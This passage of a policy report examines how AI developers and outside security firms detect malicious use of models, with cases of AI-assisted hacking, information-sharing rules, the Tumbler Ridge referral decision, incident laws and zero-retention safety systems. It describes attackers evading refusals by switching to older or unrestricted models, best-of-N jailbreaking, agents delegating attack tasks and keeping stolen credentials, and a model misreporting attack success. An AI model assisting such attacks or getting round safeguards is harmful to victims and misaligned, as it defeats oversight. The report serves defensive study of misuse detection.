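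In a third case, a Turkish-speaking operator was using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. The records on the server included payments to the operator's wallet. But the recovered conversations mostly showed the AI fixing logins, checking services and doing other routine server maintenance, and did not show it creating or installing the mining software. An investigator at the model's developer who read only these conversations could reasonably have concluded that the user was an ordinary system administrator.

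Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection" in any of the products. The cases support this for the people in the sample, most of whom got the help they wanted. They do not establish how often the safeguards fail, because someone who gave up after the first refusal would have been less likely to build a criminal operation, leave it exposed and attract a researcher's attention. Cisco also sells security products, so it shares some of Gambit's interest in persuading companies that they need their own protection.

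### What outsiders can see

An outside investigator's main advantage is that it can check what happened to the victims. When an AI agent runs a command, the result usually goes back to the model, so the developer's logs record much of the attack. But the model's reports of success can be wrong, as Claude's were in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, and the developer cannot inspect the victim's computers to verify them.

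Gambit's later work shows how an outsider can do this. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs a campaign from a server the attacker had used. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, and his colleagues found stolen data on the server, including details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards. They also found malicious code that the attacker had placed on retailers' websites to steal card details. They gave some credence to the AI's claims of success that they could not check, but only because the claims they could check had proved accurate. The campaign was still running, so they were able to contact many of the affected companies and help take down the attacker's servers.

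The same server also held evidence of which models the attacker was using. One program used Claude Opus 4.6 to direct the campaign. A second used GLM 5.2 and later DeepSeek v4 Pro, both from Chinese developers, to search for weaknesses, and a third used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash to carry out break-ins. Anthropic's logs could have included the 1,951 instructions that the operator typed into the first program, but not what the DeepSeek models did. OpenAI has reported that malicious users increasingly combine models, and an attacker's server is one of the few places where an investigator can see all the models used together.

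This case also qualifies Anthropic's statement after the Mexican attack, which cited Opus 4.6's probes as an improvement. The retail attacker chose Opus 4.6 after newer models refused to help, and used it for 260 sessions. The newer models' safeguards evidently hindered the attacker, but an older model was still available.

An attacker's files can also show what happened after a refusal. Cisco Talos followed a Spanish-speaking operator who wanted to attack apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, so the operator switched to one without such restrictions, which then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

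Outsiders can also see parts of an attack that involve no AI. According to Gambit, the attacker broke into several of the Mexican victims' systems by hand (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Those break-ins would not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs unless the attacker later discussed them with a model.

Finally, outsiders who hold the files can show them to others. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) drew on data the news agency had reviewed itself and on reports from the security firms Gambit and CloudSEK. Anthropic's claims about its November 2025 espionage case were never checked this way.

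### What outsiders miss

An outside investigator can analyse only the files that the attacker failed to protect or delete. In the retail campaign, the attacker launched 105 attack projects between September 10 and 15, 2026, and deleted 57 of them before Gambit could analyse them. Cisco Talos recovered no conversations between the French-speaking operator and the AI, so it had to infer the AI's role from instruction files and the finished tools.

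Outsiders also lack the developer's account data, so they can read a conversation without knowing who paid for the account or whether the same person has others. Axios reported that some of the attackers Talos studied appeared to be using accounts stolen from businesses. The developer is much better placed to identify the owners and close the accounts, which an outsider can only ask it to do.

This matters because attackers can return. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attack on a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The same campaign also affected government ministries and water utilities, and its infrastructure was still active in June. On one server, the attackers had installed a chat program that can connect to several models. Unit 42 discusses this campaign alongside Gambit's case but does not make clear whether the same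 people were responsible for both. If the attackers used their models, Anthropic and OpenAI could check whether the accounts were connected.

The method also works much better for hacking than for most other misuse. Hackers need servers, and coding tools leave files on them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a biological agent, or has it write fake political comments, may leave no comparable record outside the developer's systems. Security firms have little reason to look for such people, because their customers mostly pay for protection against hacking. A developer that relied on security firms to volunteer their findings would learn only about the cases they could find and wanted to publicise. Paying a firm could change what it looks for, but would not make a careful attacker's files easier to find.

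### Estimating how many actors both sides miss

If insiders and outsiders each find some malicious actors, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many neither has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish in the lake.

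Suppose that a developer's own team finds 80 malicious actors in a year. Outside researchers, working separately, find 20 actors using the same developer's models, and 10 of these are also on the developer's list. (These numbers are invented.) The developer had found 10 of the outsiders' 20, so its estimated detection rate is 50%. If 80 actors are half of the total, the total is

80 × 20 ÷ 10 = 160.

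The two lists together contain 90 different actors, because 10 appear on both. The estimate therefore implies that another 70 have escaped everyone.

The calculation assumes that attackers found by outsiders are no more or less likely than others to be found by the developer. This is doubtful, because an attacker who leaves a server open to the internet may also be careless about accounts and prompts, and so be easier for the developer to catch. Unit 42 expects such mistakes to remain the most reliable way of tracking less experienced attackers, so the outsiders' list may contain few careful attackers.

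Suppose there are really 400 actors, 100 of them careless and 300 careful. The developer catches half of the careless actors and a tenth of the careful ones, or 50 + 30 = 80. Outsiders find a fifth of the careless actors and none of the careful ones, or 20. If the two searches are independent among the careless actors, the developer has also caught 10 of those 20. The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 160 actors and a detection rate of 50%. But the true detection rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%, and both searches have missed 310 actors instead of 70.

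The formula can also exaggerate the total if outsiders mostly find people with servers and the developer mostly finds people who run many accounts, because the overlap will be small. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. With 5 shared actors instead of 10, it doubles to 320.

Nobody outside the developers can make even this rough calculation with real figures. Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't give the totals, as Martin noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). The overlap is also unknown. If Anthropic first learned of the Mexican attacker from Gambit, that attacker belongs only on the outsiders' list. Counting the attacker on both lists because the company later banned the accounts would make Anthropic's detection look better than it was.

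For every credible outside report, a developer could record whether it had already flagged the account and whether anyone had acted on the flag. These records would measure how often the developer caught careless attackers before someone else did, though not how many careful attackers it was missing.

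## Passing findings to other companies and to the police

Once a developer has identified a malicious user, it has to decide whom to tell. Banning the account protects only the developer's own models, so other companies may need a warning. If the user seems likely to hurt someone, the developer may also report them to the police or another authority. Sharing information may keep people out of danger, but sharing too much may break the law or expose innocent users.

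### The first joint disruption

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had disrupted five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models for routine work, such as translating technical papers, debugging code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave them little help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

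That assessment is long out of date, but the case is still a good example of two companies combining their information. Microsoft already tracked all five groups because it defends customers they attack. OpenAI could see what the groups had asked its models to do, and could close their accounts.

Microsoft and OpenAI could also cooperate more easily than most developers could, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models on its cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are mainly competitors.

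### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum set up a wider exchange in March 2025. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it reported that all six of its member firms had signed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Sharing is voluntary, so the agreement does not oblige members to warn each other.

Members may share weaknesses in models or safeguards, threats, and "capabilities of concern". For example, one member could tell the others about a new jailbreak, a domain that an attacker uses, or a test showing that a model can help develop a weapon.

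The Forum defines threats narrowly, as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The agreement as a whole concentrates on weapons and advanced cyber threats. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about a Kenyan account producing political tweets would be hard to fit into any of the three categories. Companies can still pass on such tips outside the agreement, but they must then work out the legal terms themselves.

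The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving detection systems, profiling malicious actors and training models to close known safety gaps.

Little is public about how much the members share. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, called the details of the agreement's use "unclear", and a later update from the Forum made them only slightly clearer. That update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), says that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could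 serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update does not give the number of warnings sent or name a malicious actor that a member caught because of one.

In the most specific example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. This makes sense because operators who lose their accounts with one developer can move to another. But the developers have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and they may share findings less readily when misuse harms strangers instead.

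The exchange also excludes some developers whose models malicious users combine with those of its members. The attacker in Gambit's retail case used Claude alongside GLM and DeepSeek models, whose developers do not belong to the Forum. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier companies, but including DeepSeek would be awkward because Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude.

### Why companies hold information back

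Competition law (usually called antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between competitors, but it is not much of an obstacle to sharing technical indicators. A competitor learns nothing about prices or product plans from the address of a malicious server, for example. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).

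Jointly deciding whom to ban is riskier. If several developers exchange names and then all refuse the same customer, the customer could call it a boycott. Distillation cases are especially difficult because some of the companies the developers would shut out are their competitors. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported that the developers were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

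Official guidance is also incomplete. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. The Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the possible topics.

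A separate dispute over slowing AI development has made contact between competitors more sensitive. Some AI companies have sought an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit alleging that four developers had already coordinated a slowdown. Warning a competitor about malware is very different from agreeing to release models more slowly, but a company defending itself against a collusion claim may become more cautious about all contact with its competitors.

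The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the clearest legal protection for sharing findings. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" for cybersecurity purposes do not violate antitrust law. They must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Another section, *Protection from liability*, protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows the rules. The act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, so it covers a list of attackers' servers much more clearly than a list of banned customers.

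It also covers only threats to information systems and the data on them, such as malware, so it excludes a question about a biological agent or a plan for a shooting. Whether it covers distillation is less clear. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wanted Congress to add distillation.

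The act may not last long enough for that. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since relied on short extensions, and the act has lapsed several times. The latest extension runs out on December 11, 2026. On December 8 the House introduced a bill to fund the government until March 19, 2027, which would also briefly extend the act, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants limits on government pressure over online speech included in it. Daniel had not seen much change in how companies share information, but he thought the uncertainty might discourage organisations that have not yet started sharing, which include many AI developers.

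Even when sharing is legal, a developer may want to protect its trade secrets, since a competitor can learn from a detailed jailbreak report how a safeguard works. The Forum's rules forbid commercial use of such material, but the sender cannot easily check what the recipient's engineers do with it. The logs may also contain other companies' secrets. Anthropic could not simply forward the conversations in which Moonshot's customers had exposed their login details. Privacy law and customer contracts also restrict sharing.

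Finally, sharing findings can reveal how detection works. If the operators of the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign had learned that investigators could recognise their repeated instruction, they could have varied its wording. A developer can reduce this risk by sending an indicator without the method used to find it, but then the recipient cannot judge the evidence. A mistake by one company could lead several others to ban the same innocent person, and each new ban might look like confirmation of the first.

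### The proposed fusion center

Governments have some information that developers and commercial suppliers cannot obtain. An intelligence agency may know that a laboratory belongs to a weapons programme, while the developer sees only a scientist asking about toxins. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center to combine the two kinds of evidence. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

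Companies would give the center high-risk prompts and outputs, patterns of suspicious behaviour and evidence of foreign misuse. The government would provide threat intelligence and produce less classified versions of it that more people could read. Hersman would start with biology. Companies would not hand over identifiable user logs, and officials could not use the shared data for law enforcement or to punish companies.

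The center could combine anonymised data itself, which would avoid the legal problem of competitors sending data to each other. Hersman also wants legal protection for companies that report weapons-related findings, because sharing them can violate export-control law and expose a developer to criminal liability.

The case for the center is strongest in biology. Intelligence about the institutions in Anthropic's five biology cases might have helped the company decide which were dangerous, and no ordinary supplier could have sold it that intelligence.

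Although the ban on identifiable logs is sensible for privacy, it would limit what the center could do. Analysts could describe the behaviour of a weapons programme, but they could not tell whether a particular account belonged to one of its scientists. The developer would have to check that itself, perhaps using names the government did not want to reveal. Hersman also expects only US citizens would receive security clearances, so some of a developer's investigators could not see the intelligence most relevant to their cases.

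In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which operates one of those channels, so he is not neutral. But proposals for new hubs are accumulating. *After Mythos*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes that the office of the US intelligence director run one. OpenAI wants a real-time hub for AI companies and cloud providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes another planned exchange. An investigator with an urgent warning should not have to work out which hub is responsible for it.

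Meserole's argument is convincing for jailbreaks and malware, which companies can already share without security clearances, but less so for classified intelligence about weapons, which the Forum has no authority to handle. A small center that handled only that intelligence would be useful without duplicating the sharing companies can already do. It would not help with a user who was planning violence within the country, because Hersman would keep it separate from domestic law enforcement.

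### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She then apparently killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

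OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a mass shooter in British Columbia, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The company said it had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations" that look for use of its models to further violence. It considered referring the account to the police but decided against it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account, that some had wanted to contact Canadian police, and that the company's leaders had decided not to. This summary of the Journal's report comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm with an interest in the dispute. Edelson notes that OpenAI confirmed the report only in part.

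OpenAI said the activity had not reached its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) described the uses that had alarmed OpenAI as "unspecified". Without seeing the conversations, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misapplied the threshold or the threshold itself was wrong.

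OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. On February 26 it disclosed that Van Rootselaar had got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI discovered this account only after the police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

By then OpenAI had changed its referral policy. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reported that Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, said it would refer the first account to the police "if it were discovered today". Canadian ministers had called a meeting with OpenAI that week "disappointing". The company promised further steps to address the government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge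 shooter's messages* (2026). Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, used the case to argue that Canada should regulate chatbots under its proposed online harms law.

### Would an outside reviewer have changed the outcome?

Hiring ordinary outside reviewers would probably not have led to a referral. OpenAI's systems had already flagged the account and its staff had examined it. A contractor applying the same threshold would have had the same reason not to refer it. If the Journal's report is right, some employees disagreed with the decision and lost the argument, and a contractor would have had even less influence.

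Outsourcing could also have made the outcome worse. An outside reviewer whose job was to decide whether a conversation broke the rules might have recommended a ban and moved on to the next flag. OpenAI's staff might then never have considered whether to call the police.

An outside specialist in threat assessment, who judges whether people who talk about violence are likely to commit it, might have interpreted the conversations differently from OpenAI's staff. A developer could also give an independent panel the power to order a referral. This would take the decision away from executives who may worry about bad publicity, but the panel would need access to private conversations and the right to send them to the police over the developer's objection. That would give outsiders much more power than hiring them to clear flags. A more modest reform would require someone new to the case to make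 a second decision whenever the developer's own reviewers disagree about a referral.

OpenAI's old threshold was hard to meet because it required the danger to be imminent, and someone can plan an attack for months without mentioning a date. But with a lower threshold, a developer would also report more people who would never attack anyone. In an invented example, a developer bans 5,000 users in a year for violent conversations, and 5 of them later attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the developer refers 50 cases to the police, including 1 of the future attackers. Under a looser one, it refers 1,000 cases, including 4 of them.

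The looser threshold identifies 3 more attackers, but the police also receive reports on another 947 people who would never have attacked anyone, or about 316 for each additional attacker. Some of those people may be writing fiction, and others may be in distress and react badly to a police visit. The looser threshold may still be worth it, since a mass shooting is so much worse than an unnecessary visit. That depends partly on whether the police have staff trained to assess the reports, which a developer cannot arrange by hiring more reviewers.

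A referral also doesn't guarantee that anyone will prevent an attack. The RCMP would have received the report more than seven months before the shooting, and nobody can know what the police would have done with it. But they could have compared it with information OpenAI didn't have, such as any earlier calls to the same address.

OpenAI did fail to detect Van Rootselaar's second account. Companies that specialise in fraud prevention link accounts through phone numbers, devices and payment details, and a developer can buy that service without asking the supplier to judge anyone's intentions. It would have worked only if she had reused something that connected the two accounts. Even then, OpenAI would only have banned her again, unless it had also treated her return as a reason to call the police.

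### Incident reports required by law

New laws in the United States and Europe require developers to report certain incidents involving frontier models, mostly severe harm and failures of control. A developer can therefore ban thousands of malicious users without having to report any of them under these laws.

| Rules | Events that require a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
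| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is death or injury because the developer loses control of the model. The third is a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk, and the fourth is harm from such a risk being realized. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious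 crime without meaningful human oversight.

Most misuse falls far short of this definition. Even the Mexican intrusion would be hard to fit into it, because the attacker directed the AI closely and did some of the work by hand. The killings in Tumbler Ridge fall far below the threshold of 50 victims.

The EU's broader definition includes an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. A killing that a chatbot helped someone plan could qualify, although lawyers might disagree about how much the chatbot had to contribute. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

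But even the EU rules generally apply only after harm has happened, so they would not require a developer to report a worrying account that it had banned before anyone was hurt. A law aimed at cases like Tumbler Ridge would have to create a duty to warn, with its own threshold and safeguards for the people developers report.

Some laws require reports of ordinary misuse. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. China's rules for generative AI go much further and require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities. In a country that punishes political speech, such a duty can make a developer report users for their political views.

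The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions of reportable incidents and warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. Both points are reasonable, since too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. But the Forum's members would themselves have to report, and they benefit from narrow definitions. An exemption for information shared between companies should not let them discuss a reportable incident with competitors while keeping it from the government.

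California, New York and the EU all make the developer responsible for reporting incidents, even if it hires a supplier to gather the evidence or draft the report. Outsourcing can also make it harder to meet the deadlines. If a contractor's reviewer recognises a serious incident on Friday and the developer hears about it on Monday, a regulator could argue that the deadline runs from Friday. Under New York's 72-hour rule, that would leave the developer almost no time to investigate. The developer's contract should require the supplier to report possible incidents immediately, including at weekends, and name someone at the developer who can decide what to do.

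## Enterprise logs that the developer does not keep

Many business customers use AI models under zero data retention, so the developer has no old conversations for an investigator to read. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models because it wanted to look for misuse across many requests. OpenAI responded that it could look for such misuse without keeping customers' data, and Anthropic soon announced a similar system. In both systems, software searches for misuse and the customer's staff read the conversations it flags.

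The older form of zero data retention still left the developer with some records. Anthropic discards prompts and responses but keeps the results of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep the contents of a flagged session for up to two years. It therefore loses mainly the conversations that its classifiers did not flag at the time.

### Why single requests can look harmless

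In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any one of these questions, but the combination is more suspicious.

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only about 1 to 1,000. A developer that blocked the user at this point would block about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. But if it can connect five different clues of the same strength, the odds become

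(1 ÷ 10,000) × 10⁵ = 10, or 10 to 1.

A system that forgets each request after checking it never gets beyond the first clue.

This calculation (with invented numbers) assumes that the clues are independent, which they rarely are. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, might ask all five questions in one afternoon. The developer may need a long investigation to learn that the user is a penetration tester, while the employer can look up the person's job.

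Attackers can also exploit the lack of memory. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance, 500 attempts have a 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92% chance of at least one success.

A developer keeps the classifier results, so it could catch a crude version of this by counting flags, but counting doesn't help if every step looks innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A request to one of those agents could have been just to check whether a login worked.

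The developer could keep short notes on each conversation instead of the full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that any system for detecting behaviour over time has to store some information, so the disagreement is about how much of the original content to keep. Notes protect privacy better, but they contain only what the developer already knew to look for. Investigators with the full text can search it again when they learn what else to look for, such as the repeated instruction in the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign.

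### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for what it calls covered models. These include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and biological misuse. Later 5.1 and 5.2 versions are also covered. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but a business with zero data retention had to turn retention on before it could use these models.

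By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it. A log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period" but gave no specific argument for 30 days. Thirty days would have covered the three weeks in which one criminal group used a stolen API key, but an attacker who knew the limit could spread an operation over several months.

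In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and saw real risks to the company if competitors did not adopt a similar one. This is better evidence than most that Anthropic thought the logs were useful, because a developer has little reason to annoy customers such as banks over a measure it considers worthless.

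### Why customers objected

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Customers told Anthropic that adding another "trusted data vendor" was a lot of work. They would have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

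The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, not business secrets as such, and it allows one company to store personal data for another. CX Today's further claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too strong. However, the GDPR sets conditions that make it inconvenient to involve each additional company.

Under the GDPR, a bank that decides why and how to use its clients' data is the "controller", and a company that handles the data for the bank is a "processor". A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Before it brings in another company, called a subprocessor, it needs the controller's written authorisation. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce each new subprocessor in advance so that the controller can object. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the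 subprocessor, and it remains liable to the controller if the subprocessor breaks them.

Suppose a bank in the EU buys an assistant from a software company, which runs it on a developer's model. If the developer hires a moderation firm to read flagged conversations, it has to tell the software company, which has to tell the bank. Either may object. If the reviewers work in the Philippines, as some of OpenAI's do, the companies also need a legal basis for sending personal data there, usually standard contract clauses.

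A developer that searches all its customers' logs for malicious actors may be pursuing its own purpose instead of following each customer's instructions. The GDPR treats a processor that does this as a controller for that work, so the developer would need its own legal basis. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can provide one, but the developer has to weigh that interest against the privacy of the people in the logs.

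In the United States, the main federal restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. It is unsettled how far the act covers conversations with an AI model, so a cautious developer would assume that it might apply to them.

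One exception allows disclosure with consent, which a developer can obtain in its contracts. Others allow disclosures that are necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's rights and property. A provider may also tell the government about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. So if the customer has agreed, the act is not much of an obstacle to hiring reviewers who follow the developer's instructions. It would be a much greater obstacle to giving conversations to a threat intelligence supplier for the supplier's own database.

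Professional secrecy rules can be stricter. A law firm that lets outsiders read a client's documents may endanger legal privilege, which protects those documents from disclosure in court. In Germany, lawyers and doctors can commit a crime by revealing a client's or patient's secrets. They may use outside service providers but must bind those providers to secrecy. American hospitals need a special contract with any company that handles patient records for them, and that company needs one with each of its subcontractors.

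Many customers wanted flags to be reviewed by their own employees, who already had the training and clearance to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The customers did not object to review itself, and Anthropic accepts that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

This is also a strong argument against sending such logs to an outside supplier. A bank that will not let Anthropic's staff read its files is unlikely to let a contractor's staff read them, and each extra company with access is another place a breach can happen.

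### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Bloomberg reported that the early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

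OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the customer's prompts and responses in storage the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content but only the customer holds the encryption keys. An automated system examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can then act against the account, but its staff cannot read the conversations.

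OpenAI can therefore respond to misuse even if the customer does nothing, but it has to decide on very little evidence. An alert about severe hacking activity may be about a criminal or a penetration tester, and OpenAI's investigators cannot use the patterns of behaviour they normally rely on in such cases. A customer that OpenAI wrongly suspends can appeal, but it may have to hand over the conversations it wanted to keep private. In a talk titled *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on private infrastructure, listed appeals among the difficulties with such systems.

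Child sexual abuse material is an exception because of the legal duty to report it. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible abuse material and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention. The reviewers don't need a history of the user's behaviour, since a single image can be illegal.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers to one. The documentation also shows that OpenAI's promise of zero data retention is less firm than it sounded in August, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. Under one option, "Private Retention", OpenAI stores these customers' content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and people may read it only if the law requires them to.

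The other option, "Safety Retention", lets OpenAI keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them, when OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing severe risks. It is similar to Anthropic's 30-day rule, except that OpenAI imposes it on selected customers. Telling customers in advance is fair to those who are honest, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to move its work elsewhere.

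### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. The company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of large American banks, so the work probably began before OpenAI's announcement. A public beta opened on November 23 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

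In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For almost twelve weeks, it therefore did not store the data from this use that it had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have considered these customers unlikely to cause harm, but it would have had trouble finding out if anyone misused the models through their accounts.

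EFS stores prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer decides who has access and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Anthropic's automated system examines a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not published the length of the window, so customers cannot tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to evade the system.

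When the system detects suspected misuse, it creates a "Safety Case", a record that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the record, reads the flagged conversations in the customer's storage and reports back to Anthropic, whose employees do not read the conversations.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
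| Location of the stored content | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's in the alternative version |
| Holder of the encryption keys | Provider, or the customer if eligible | Customer, if it chooses | Customer |
| Recipient of the flag | Anthropic, when it holds the data | Customer | Customer, with category and severity going to OpenAI |
| People who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

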